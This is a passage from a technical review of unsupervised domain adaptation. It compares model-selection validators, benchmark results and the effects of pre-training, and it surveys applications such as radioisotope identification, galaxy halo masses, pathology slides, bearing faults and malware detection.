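In a larger study a year later, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) saved 1,000,000 checkpoints from ten algorithms on 31 tasks and scored them with 35 variants of eight validators. They left out reverse validation because it cannot rank individual checkpoints. For DANN and MMD, the best validator was accuracy on held-out source images, which uses no target data.

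The next table shows their average results for each collection, including a four-domain version of DomainNet. Each accuracy is an average over the five training runs that the validator ranked highest.

| Method and validator | Office-31 | Office-Home | DomainNet | All 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 82.9% | 63.0% | 50.3% | 61.9% |
| DANN, oracle | 87.6% | 68.1% | 57.2% | 67.6% |
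| DANN, source accuracy | 83.6% | 63.5% | 50.3% | 62.2% |
| MMD, oracle | 86.2% | 66.9% | 56.2% | 66.5% |
| MMD, source accuracy | 80.3% | 63.3% | 50.3% | 61.5% |
| MCC, oracle | 88.7% | 71.4% | 61.6% | 70.9% |
| MCC, cluster agreement | 84.9% | 68.2% | 60.9% | 68.6% |

When models were selected without target labels, DANN's gain over the baseline shrank from 5.7 points to 0.3, and MMD ended slightly below the baseline. On DomainNet, every run started from the source-only network, which had the highest source accuracy, so selecting by source accuracy returned that network instead of any adapted one. The same happened on MNIST to MNIST-M, where DANN could reach 92.2% but the selected model scored 57.6%, the same as the baseline.

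MCC kept most of its gain. The validator that worked best for MCC clusters the source and target features and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted labels. Adaptation can therefore work without target labels, but no validator in this study could find the alignment methods' good checkpoints.

Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to choose the validator for each algorithm, so a user without those labels could get worse results than these figures. They also trained everything with Adam, which Rangwani and colleagues found worse than plain gradient descent for adversarial adaptation, so DANN may be able to perform better than it does in the table.

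Validators still do not reliably pick a good model. In tests on medical images, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) found that the candidates usually included a good adapted model. But many validators picked one that did worse than the source-only baseline, and many misranked the checkpoints.

### Images, text, tables and brain signals

Lalou and colleagues built SKADA-Bench to test domain adaptation on more than photographs. It covers 51 shifts from eight real datasets, plus four simulated shifts. Most of the 20 "shallow" methods in the benchmark work on fixed features, which for photographs and text come from pre-trained networks.

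The benchmark uses nested cross-validation. An outer split holds out a fifth of the data for the final test. The researchers split the rest again to train the method with each setting and score it with a validator that uses no target labels. They then use the best setting for a final model, which they test on the held-out data. For the shallow methods, they repeat both splits five times.

The table compares the baseline with two of the most reliable methods. Both apply a linear transformation to the source features before training a classifier. Linear optimal transport matches the means as well as the covariances.

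| Data | Source-only baseline | CORAL | Linear optimal transport | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 65% | 65% | 66% | 89% |
| Office-Home | 56% | 57% | 57% | 80% |
| MNIST and USPS | 54% | 62% | 64% | 96% |
| Newsgroup posts | 59% | 73% | 82% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 70% | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Mushrooms | 72% | 72% | 76% | 100% |
| Phishing websites | 91% | 92% | 91% | 97% |
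| Brain signals | 55% | 62% | 61% | 64% |

The benefit depends heavily on the data. Linear transport gained 23 points on newsgroup posts and at most one point on the two Office collections. On brain signals, CORAL closed most of the gap to a model trained on target labels. On Amazon reviews, that gap was only 3 points, and neither method narrowed it.

Two other simple linear methods ranked well overall. One computes principal components from both domains together, and the other aligns the principal components of the source with those of the target. Reweighting mostly scored close to the baseline on real data, probably because the domains did not overlap enough.

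More flexible methods could improve accuracy more but were riskier. One method shifts and rescales the features to minimise the MMD. It raised accuracy from 59% to 97% on newsgroup posts and from 72% to 85% on mushrooms, but lowered it from 70% to 63% on reviews and from 55% to 50% on brain signals. Transfer component analysis, the early MMD method of Pan and colleagues, scored 4% on Office-31 and 2% on Office-Home.

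Yet transfer component analysis was the most accurate method on the simulated subspace shift, at 62% against a baseline of 19%. Results in the other simulations also depended heavily on the type of shift. A nonlinear version of optimal transport raised accuracy from 66% to 82% under conditional shift, equal to training on target labels, but lowered it from 85% to 60% under label shift. Under covariate shift, reweighting helped significantly only when the classifier was linear. A more flexible classifier could fit the source and target regions at once, so the weights made little difference.

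Lalou and colleagues also trained deep networks on four of the collections.

| Method | MNIST and USPS | Office-31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 85% | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| Deep CORAL | 93% | 77% | 59% | 54% |
| DAN | 86% | 75% | 56% | 53% |
| DANN | 90% | 79% | 59% | 41% |
| MDD | 87% | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| MCC | 93% | 83% | 66% | 53% |
| Trained on target labels | 98% | 96% | 83% | 56% |

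On digits, every alignment method in the table improved on the baseline. On the Office collections, their effects ranged from a 2-point loss to a 2-point gain, differences too small to mean much when the results come from a single outer split. On brain signals, which have only 288 examples per domain, the two adversarial methods lost 13 and 14 points. Linear transport with fixed features scored 61% on the same signals, higher than any deep network, including the one trained on target labels.

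The validators again varied widely. Across all methods and collections, the correlation between score and target accuracy was 0.71 for reverse validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, and at most 0.06 for prediction entropy, DEV and neighbourhood density. Even with the two better validators, a score close to 1 could go with an accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Lalou and colleagues did not try reverse validation on the deep methods because training every network twice would have taken too much computation. Like Musgrave and colleagues, they used target accuracy to choose a validator for each method, so their results are still somewhat optimistic.

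### WILDS and DomainBed

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2022) added unlabelled data to a collection of shifts that occur in practice, such as those between hospitals or between wildlife cameras. The alignment methods DANN and CORAL did not consistently beat training on the labelled data alone.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed and used it to test DANN, MMD and CORAL. DomainBed tests domain generalisation, where target inputs are unavailable during training, so the penalties can only match the source domains to one another. No method beat ordinary training by more than about a point on average. The same penalties might help more if they could use target inputs.

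### Better networks and more unlabelled data

Switching to a different network can help more than adapting the original one. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared ResNet-50, the usual choice in adaptation research, with newer networks of similar size, including Swin, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 and Swin had the same ImageNet pre-training and then trained on source labels only.

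| Task | ResNet-50, target accuracy | Swin, target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: real photographs → clip art | 44.9% | 55.5% |
| Office-Home: art → product pictures | 53.3% | 72.6% |
| Bird photographs → drawings | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Places in the US → places in Asia | 36.1% | 42.5% |

On the first task, the best adaptation method for ResNet-50 reached 54.5%, a point below Swin with no adaptation at all.

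Adaptation could still improve the newer networks, but by less. On the same task, the best method's relative gain over the source-only baseline fell from 20% (about 9 points) with ResNet-50 to 7% (about 4 points) with Swin. From art to product pictures, the relative gain fell from 18% to 8%. The ranking of the methods also changed. On DomainNet, CDAN did better than PMTrans, a much newer method designed for transformers, when both used the same transformer.

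Kalluri and colleagues also investigated why published results disagree so much. They took the official code for several methods, switched off the adaptation and trained on the source data alone. The accuracies should have been the same, but they varied considerably. One method's code used a deeper classifier, for example, and another averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test image. Some of the gains that papers credit to a new penalty may therefore come from such details.

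Adding unlabelled target data hardly improved accuracy. Removing 75% of the target images lowered accuracy by about 1 point when transferring from real photographs to clip art. When transferring from paintings to photographs, accuracy levelled off with 10% to 15% of the images. By contrast, doubling the labelled source data raised target accuracy by up to 10%. The domain classifier's accuracy also stopped improving once it had about a quarter of the target images, which may explain why adversarial methods gained nothing from the rest.

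Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict between this result and the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, in which more unlabelled data tightens the bound. An upper bound can fall without the error falling, but the result suggests that the number of target images rarely limits these methods.

### The choice of pre-training data

The images used for pre-training also had a large effect. Kalluri and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50 on a million images from ImageNet, iNaturalist (wildlife) or Places-205 (scenes), then applied four adaptation methods.

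| Task | Pre-training | No adaptation | MDD | Best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs → clip art | ImageNet | 41.5% | 42.4% | 50.8% |
| Bird photographs → drawings | ImageNet | 50.2% | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Bird photographs → drawings | iNaturalist | 58.8% | 63.7% | 67.5% |
| US → Asian places | ImageNet | 34.6% | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| US → Asian places | Places-205 | 42.0% | 37.9% | 40.2% |

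For birds, suitable pre-training and adaptation each improved accuracy, and together they added 17 points. For places, suitable pre-training added 7.4 points, but all four adaptation methods reduced accuracy, regardless of which images the network was pre-trained on. One possible cause is that a type of place common in one region may be rare in another, which makes the class proportions unequal.

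These experiments used the settings recommended in each method's original paper. Most adaptation researchers have chosen settings using target labels, so the results probably overstate how much adaptation helps on the standard tasks. But nobody had tuned the recommended settings for Swin or for photographs of places, so better ones might recover some of the gains missing there.

Other studies also suggest that pre-training matters. *PAS* (2026) cites one in which the best pre-training, without access to the target, beat the best adaptation methods. It cites another, on transfer from synthetic to real images, in which no adaptation method beat the source-only baseline when the network had no pre-training. These results fit Siry and colleagues' finding that pre-training often pairs the classes correctly before alignment begins.

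### Does alignment still help large pre-trained models?

Alignment can still improve the accuracy of the much larger models in use in 2025 and 2026, but the gain is often small, and several newer methods improve accuracy in other ways. These models are trained on huge, varied image collections, so their features already transfer well. On Office-Home, a source-only vision transformer scores 78.7%, about 21 points above the older figure for DANN with a ResNet.

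The clearest evidence for alignment comes from Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Self-Supervised Vision Transformer and Synergistic Cross-Domain Alignment*. They froze DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images to produce consistent features for altered copies of the same picture, then added a few trainable layers and trained these with and without an MMD penalty.

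| Collection | Added layers | Source labels only | With MMD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 1 | 79.8% | 81.0% | 1.2 |
| Office-Home | 5 | 78.6% | 82.1% | 3.5 |
| Office-31 | 4 | 91.5% | 91.9% | 0.4 |
| Office-31 | 5 | 90.9% | 91.5% | 0.6 |
| VisDA | 4 | 74.4% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| VisDA | 5 | 75.2% | 82.6% | 7.4 |

MMD helped in every case. On VisDA it raised accuracy by 8.1 points, and nearly three quarters of that gain came from two of the twelve classes, knives (66% to 98%) and people (22% to 61%). Accuracy fell slightly on bicycles and buses. On Office-Home the gain was 3.5 points, but part of it made up for the extra layers, which lowered accuracy when the network trained on source labels alone. Compared with the source-only model without those layers, the gain was 2.3 points.

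Abedi and colleagues chose the penalty weight based on accuracy in the target domain. This probably made little difference, because the three weights they tried on Office-Home gave average accuracies between 80.6% and 81.0%.

Freezing the main network also makes it easier to tell what adaptation contributes. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026), a study of sentiment classification, notes that most earlier work obscured this by adapting and fine-tuning the whole network at once. It found that adding a contrastive loss to DANN or MMD lowered accuracy with small frozen language models.

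Using a larger frozen model sometimes improved accuracy too. In Abedi and colleagues' experiments with five added layers and the MMD penalty, switching from DINOv2 base to DINOv2 large raised accuracy on Office-Home from 82.1% to 84.9% but lowered it on VisDA from 82.6% to 80.2%. Methods that retrain the whole transformer can do better. PMTrans, which mixes image patches from the two domains, scored 88.9% on Office-Home, about 10 points above the source-only transformer. It combines several techniques, so the gain cannot be attributed to matching distributions alone.

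In 2026, Jiao and colleagues reported that, with pre-trained weights, their contrastive-adversarial method scored below ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, in all their single-source comparisons. They conclude that their method currently has its greatest advantage when the network is trained from scratch.

### Using descriptions and better labels instead

Vision-language models can classify target images without any source data. CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text, compares an image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. *Preserving Clusters in Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Vuong, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP scores 71.2% on the art images in Office-Home, 50.4% on clip art, 81.4% on product pictures and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The average of 71.4% is also well above that older DANN figure.

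Methods that adapt CLIP typically keep its image encoder fixed and adjust the text prompts. Prompts learned from three labelled domains and applied to the fourth raised the average to 75.2%. Vuong and colleagues found that aligning source and target prompts had little further effect. They attribute much of the progress in this area to using CLIP's own predictions as provisional labels for the target images and training further on those labels.

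When the researchers fitted prompts to the true target labels, accuracy was between 91.6% and 99.6%. The frozen image features therefore separated the target classes quite well, and the remaining difficulty was attaching the right description to each group. Matching the overall distributions of source and target features does not address that difficulty.

Object detection has moved in a similar direction. In a common approach called Mean Teacher, a running average of the network being trained labels the target images. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander, 2025) replaced this average with a detector built on a large frozen DINOv2 model. Although the detector was trained only on source labels, it labelled the target images more accurately than Mean Teacher did.

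Lavoie and colleagues then trained a smaller network on those labels. They also trained it to reproduce DINOv2's features for each image in both domains, a form of alignment that replaces matching source features to target features. Because each image has its own features to match, the penalty doesn't push a target object's features towards those of a source object from another class. The complete method beat the previous best results by 7.6 percentage points on one set of driving scenes and by 2.3 on another. The better labels and the new alignment both contributed to these gains.

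## How do they perform outside standard image benchmarks?

Scientists and engineers often have no pre-trained model like DINOv2 for their instruments' data, but they may have a simulator that can produce as much labelled data as they need. Simulations never match measurements exactly, so unsupervised adaptation is a natural fit.

### Identifying radioisotopes

A gamma-ray spectrum shows how many photons a detector counted at each energy, and each radioactive isotope produces characteristic peaks. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) trained networks on 1.4 million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes and tested them on real spectra from two kinds of handheld detector, one with lanthanum bromide crystals and one with sodium iodide crystals. In a third task, one program simulated the source spectra and another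 simulated the target spectra, and each spectrum combined up to 14 of 55 isotopes.

The table gives averages over five networks, including a simple multilayer network and three transformers. For the mixtures, the score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute errors in the isotopes' shares. Predicting shares of 70% and 30% for an even mixture of two isotopes would score 0.8.

| Method | Lanthanum bromide | Sodium iodide | Simulated mixtures |
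|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 76.7% | 76.4% | 0.64 |
| ADDA | 83.2% | 82.1% | 0.65 |
| Deep CORAL | 86.3% | 86.4% | 0.64 |
| MMD | 88.4% | 88.7% | 0.64 |
| DANN | 91.4% | 89.7% | 0.67 |
| SimCLR | 85.3% | 86.3% | 0.62 |
| Trained on target labels | 100% | 100% | 0.89 |

On the real spectra, MMD and DANN gained 12 to 15 points. SimCLR gained 9 to 10 points without comparing the domains. It trains the network to give similar features to two noisy copies of the same target spectrum, so some of the benefit may come simply from training on target data. On the simulated mixtures, DANN closed only 12% of the gap to a network trained on target labels, and no method helped the convolutional network.

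Alignment can correct a model's reliance on the wrong part of a spectrum. The lanthanum bromide detector produces its own X-ray peak at 32 keV, and a source-only transformer relied on this peak when classifying a potassium-40 spectrum. After training with MMD, it used the isotope's real peak at 1,460 keV instead, and its accuracy on potassium-40 rose from 17% to 83%.

Two-dimensional plots of the features suggested almost the opposite of the scores. In the plots that Lalor and colleagues examined most closely, DANN visibly mixed the two simulated domains, although it helped little there. Accuracy on the real spectra rose by more than 10 points, but they could hardly see any improvement in alignment.

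The researchers searched 100 settings for each method and network. The best weight for the MMD penalty on lanthanum bromide spectra ranged from 11 to 871 depending on the network, so a user could not safely copy it from one network to another. They also kept the labels of their target validation set, which may have given them an advantage that a real user would lack.

Xu, Vu and colleagues also adapted a network from simulated to experimental data, using ultrasonic signals to classify damage in concrete. In *Bridging Simulation and Experiment* (2025), they report 77.6% accuracy, higher than an unadapted network and six other adaptation methods. Their method combines DANN with minimum class confusion and a self-supervised loss, so alignment accounts for only part of the improvement.

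### Estimating the masses of galaxy halos

Every galaxy sits inside a halo of dark matter, whose mass astronomers cannot observe directly. In *HaloFlow II*, Garuda, Hahn and colleagues (2026) estimated this mass from a galaxy's brightness, size and shape in simulated telescope images. They used three simulations, TNG, EAGLE and SIMBA, which model the physics of galaxy formation differently. Each simulation served in turn as the unlabelled target, standing in for the real universe.

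The researchers first train an encoder and a predictor on labelled galaxies from two simulations, using DANN or an MMD penalty to align these with unlabelled galaxies from the third. They then freeze this network and use its outputs to train a second model on one of the labelled simulations. The second model gives a probability distribution for the logarithm of the halo's mass.

The error measure β is the distance between the true value and the median of the predicted distribution, divided by that distribution's standard deviation. If the distributions are normal and correctly calibrated, the median β is 0.67, and 68% of true values lie within one standard deviation. The table gives the median β and, in brackets, the share of true values within one predicted standard deviation.

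| Final training → test | No adaptation | DANN | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNG → EAGLE | 1.66 (31%) | 1.18 (44%) | 0.76 (60%) |
| TNG → SIMBA | 1.12 (45%) | 0.95 (52%) | 0.94 (53%) |
| EAGLE → TNG | 1.26 (35%) | 1.38 (31%) | 1.10 (46%) |
| EAGLE → SIMBA | 1.37 (34%) | 1.50 (30%) | 1.32 (37%) |
| SIMBA → TNG | 1.11 (46%) | 0.89 (58%) | 0.64 (70%) |
| SIMBA → EAGLE | 1.62 (32%) | 1.06 (48%) | 0.70 (64%) |

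MMD reduced β in all six cases, while DANN increased it in both cases where the final model trained on EAGLE. Even MMD made little difference when the model was transferred from EAGLE to SIMBA. Garuda and colleagues note that black holes in SIMBA heat and expel gas more strongly, which changes how a galaxy's appearance relates to its halo. The model cannot learn a relation that is missing from the training simulations, even if alignment makes the two populations of galaxies look alike.

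The comparison somewhat favours adaptation because the adapted encoders learned from two labelled simulations and the unadapted model from only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra labels. A model can also lower β by widening its error bars without making its predictions more accurate. For TNG to EAGLE, a standard method that estimates a galaxy's stellar mass and converts it to a halo mass had a β of 0.94, which was better than DANN or no adaptation but worse than MMD.

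A search over six settings gave similar validation losses for MMD, and the researchers used one weight and one kernel width throughout. DANN was much harder to tune, and the researchers slowed its schedule for λ and changed which layer's output they passed to the second model after seeing poor results. The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the table does not isolate the effect of replacing the adversary with a formula.

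### Why matching can distort a continuous output

Matching the feature distributions of two domains also matches the distributions of their predictions. Zhao and colleagues showed that this forces errors when class proportions differ between the domains. In regression, matching can distort both the mean and the scale of the predictions.

Suppose the logarithm of halo mass is normally distributed in both domains, with mean 12.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in the source, and mean 12.8 and standard deviation 0.3 in the target. If the features match exactly and the predictor is perfect on the source, its target predictions must also have mean 12.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Even if it ranks the target galaxies perfectly, it will predict

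12.5 + (0.5/0.3)(y − 12.8)

for a galaxy whose true value is y. It predicts 12.0 when the truth is 12.5, and 13.0 when the truth is 13.1. The root-mean-square error is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in mass.

No other predictor can avoid this cost. Let W₂ be the Wasserstein distance based on squared movements. Pairing each prediction with its own true value is one way of turning the distribution of predictions into the distribution of truths, so the root-mean-square error in each domain is at least the W₂ distance between them. If the predictions have the same distribution in both domains, the triangle inequality gives

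RMSE_S + RMSE_T ≥ W₂(Y_S, Y_T).

In the example, the right side is 0.36. Reducing the target error below that means accepting some error in the source.

Classifiers are less sensitive than regression models to changes in feature scale. Stretching the features does not reduce a classifier's accuracy as long as each example stays on the correct side of the decision boundary, but it changes a regression model's predictions unless the model corrects for it.

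If the output itself is aligned, the network has no later layer that can correct the scale. When Garuda and colleagues tried to align DANN's two outputs, stellar mass and halo mass, across simulations, β was higher than with no adaptation. They suggest that this removed information the second model needed. Their final version of DANN passed 32 features to the second model instead. MMD worked well even when the second model received only the two predicted masses, but its penalty acted on 32 features earlier in the network.

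### When alignment changes what the network looks at

A digital slide of tissue can contain billions of pixels, so pathology systems cut it into patches. A large pre-trained model converts each patch into features, and a smaller network combines them into one description of the slide. In the most common design, the smaller network transforms each patch's features with a projection layer, then averages the results using learned attention weights that add up to 1.

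*AdaptMIL* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) adapts such systems from one hospital to another, where staff may stain and scan tissue differently. It keeps the pre-trained model frozen and adds an alignment penalty on the slide descriptions.

This standard approach often lowered accuracy. The table below shows results for distinguishing two types of lung cancer, using 489 slides from six hospitals, which give 30 source-target pairs. The column headings name three pre-trained models and give their source-only balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Each cell shows the change in points from standard alignment, then from the researchers' two-stage method.

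| Discrepancy | UNI (79.8%) | CONCH-1.5 (86.0%) | H0-mini (84.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | +2.5, +6.0 | +0.8, +2.4 | −3.4, +3.3 |
| Local MMD | −6.7, +4.0 | −9.7, +2.2 | −20.2, +2.6 |
| CORAL | −6.8, +5.4 | −3.8, +2.2 | −19.5, +3.5 |
| DANN | −0.4, +1.6 | −0.8, +0.6 | +0.2, +1.9 |

Vardi and colleagues traced the problem to the attention weights. Standard alignment increased the share of attention on the 50 highest-weighted patches with every combination of model and discrepancy. With UNI and MMD, the share rose to 2.8 times its source-only value.

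Suppose, for example, that some patches have the feature value 0 in both hospitals, while staining differences give the others +1 in the source and −1 in the target. The network could change its projection layer to remove the effect of the stain, as intended. But it could also put all its attention on the patches with value 0. The slide descriptions would then match, even though the other patches differ as much as before and may contain the best evidence of the cancer type.

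Concentrated attention is not necessarily bad, and the researchers do not claim that it lowers accuracy by itself. But their two-stage method, which prevents alignment from influencing attention, worked much better:

1. Train the projection layer with the source labels and the alignment penalty, giving every patch equal weight.
2. Freeze the projection layer, and train the attention weights on source labels alone.

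With UNI, training in two stages and applying the MMD penalty only in the first raised accuracy from 79.8% to 85.8%, closing more than 80% of the gap to a system trained and tested at the same hospital. Two stages without alignment reached 81.4%, so 1.6 of the 6 points came from the training schedule. Keeping the penalty active in the second stage reduced accuracy to 83.2%, which supports the explanation that the penalty interferes with attention.

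The comparison may exaggerate the harm from standard alignment, because both methods used the same penalty weights. For MMD and CORAL, these were the weights that scored highest for the two-stage method in a separate test on target data. The standard approach might have done better with different weights. The two-stage method was not very sensitive to the weights. Changing the MMD weight from 0.5 to 20 changed its accuracy by less than a point.

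Standard alignment also worked well for ranking kidney-cancer patients by risk of death. With UNI, it raised the share of comparable patient pairs ranked correctly from 0.613 to 0.641, compared with 0.637 for the two-stage method. Attention on the top 50 patches rose by a factor of only 1.2. It is unclear why the interference is weaker here.

### When the target has no faults

A newly installed machine can have plenty of data from normal operation but none from a breakdown. In *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, Wang, Li and Shi (2026) transferred a fault detector from one type of ball bearing to another. They used a vibration recording of the first bearing that ended in failure, and adapted the detector with eight seconds of normal vibration from the second.

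Here, training should match only the normal examples across domains and keep the faulty ones separate. About a fifth of the source examples are faulty, and matching the whole distributions exactly would give them the same features as normal target examples. If only the normal examples were matched, the best domain classifier would still be right about 60% of the time, because it could recognise every fault as coming from the source. Wang and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss is lowest in exactly this arrangement if the label predictor makes no mistakes on the available data.

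The method adds a loss that penalises the network for predicting a fault on normal target data. This is a form of supervision, since it relies on knowing that the target examples are normal. The parts of the method were tested separately, with five runs of each version.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every example | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Source-only baseline | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
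| MMD | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| DANN | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DANN, MMD and normal-data loss | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of faults detected, and F1 combines the two. F1 is a poor guide here because two thirds of the test examples are faulty, so a detector that always raises the alarm scores almost as well as the best method. DANN found many more faults than the source-only model, and the extra loss removed nearly all the false alarms. Adding MMD to DANN made little difference.

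The extra loss helped more when the researchers added steady vibrations like those from nearby rotating parts. With these vibrations, the other methods flagged nearly every example, with a precision of 0.26 to 0.30, while the full method reached 0.37 to 0.48. The full method did worse than DANN in one test where heavy noise had corrupted the normal target data. These results all come from one pair of bearings on the same test rig. The researchers also set the main adversarial weight by experiment.

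### Malware that changes every month

Malware detectors lose accuracy as new families of malicious software appear. In *LFreeDA* (2025), Li and Bertino adapt a detector to each new month's programs without labelling them. In their main dataset, 27% to 50% of a month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

Their network splits each program's features into a part shared by both domains and a domain-specific part, to keep alignment from discarding information needed to classify the target. The two parts together must reconstruct the input, while a penalty keeps the domain-specific part small, which pushes useful detail into the shared part. Johansson and colleagues similarly suggested making encoders reconstruct their inputs.

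The network then labels the new programs, and the method discards doubtful labels before training a final detector on the rest. Li and Bertino report that this raised accuracy by up to 12.6% over no adaptation and came within 4% of training on true labels. It also matched an earlier adversarial method that used 300 labelled target programs, so the earlier method may be an alternative for anyone able to label that many. On another dataset, where some classes had very few programs, the new method fell short of the earlier one. It worked best when every class had at least 244 target examples.

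### What separates the successes from the failures

Overlap between the domains seems to help, but it is hard to measure in a way that predicts success. In the radioisotope study, a linear classifier could rank a random target spectrum above a random source spectrum 96% of the time for the two simulations, and about 86% and 79% of the time for real spectra. By this measure, alignment helped most where the raw inputs overlapped most. But a comparison within each isotope gave the opposite ranking, with distances between the domains about 1.9 times those within a domain for real spectra and 1.4 times for the two simulations. The mixtures were also a harder task, so these three cases cannot settle whether overlap helps.

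Unequal class proportions are a likely cause of some of the failures in pathology. Vardi and colleagues put equal numbers of each class in every source batch, but could not do the same for unlabelled target slides. In their cancer-detection task, only 16% to 30% of each hospital's slides contain cancer. Exactly matching the feature distribution of these slides to that of a source that is half cancer would force the two domains' error rates to add up to at least 20 to 34 percentage points, depending on the hospital. Standard MMD alignment lowered balanced accuracy on this task by 10.3 points with CONCH-1.5 and 10.9 with H0-mini, but only 0.5 with UNI.

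Class proportions cannot fully explain the results, however. With the same imbalance, the two-stage method raised accuracy by 6.1 points with UNI and 8.1 with H0-mini, and lowered it by 0.8 with CONCH-1.5. Its first stage produces only a projection layer, and its second stage can learn a new decision rule from source labels without having to match the target.

These failures were not visible in the training losses. In one lung-cancer example, standard alignment ended 3.2 points below the source-only system and the two-stage method ended 17.7 points above it, but the two methods had similar source-loss and MMD curves. Even the two-stage method with MMD did worse than no adaptation in 4 of the 30 hospital pairs with UNI and 11 of 30 with CONCH-1.5.

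A hospital would therefore need its own labelled slides to know whether adaptation had helped. The six hospitals in the lung-cancer study had only 35 to 134 slides each, too few to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points reliably.
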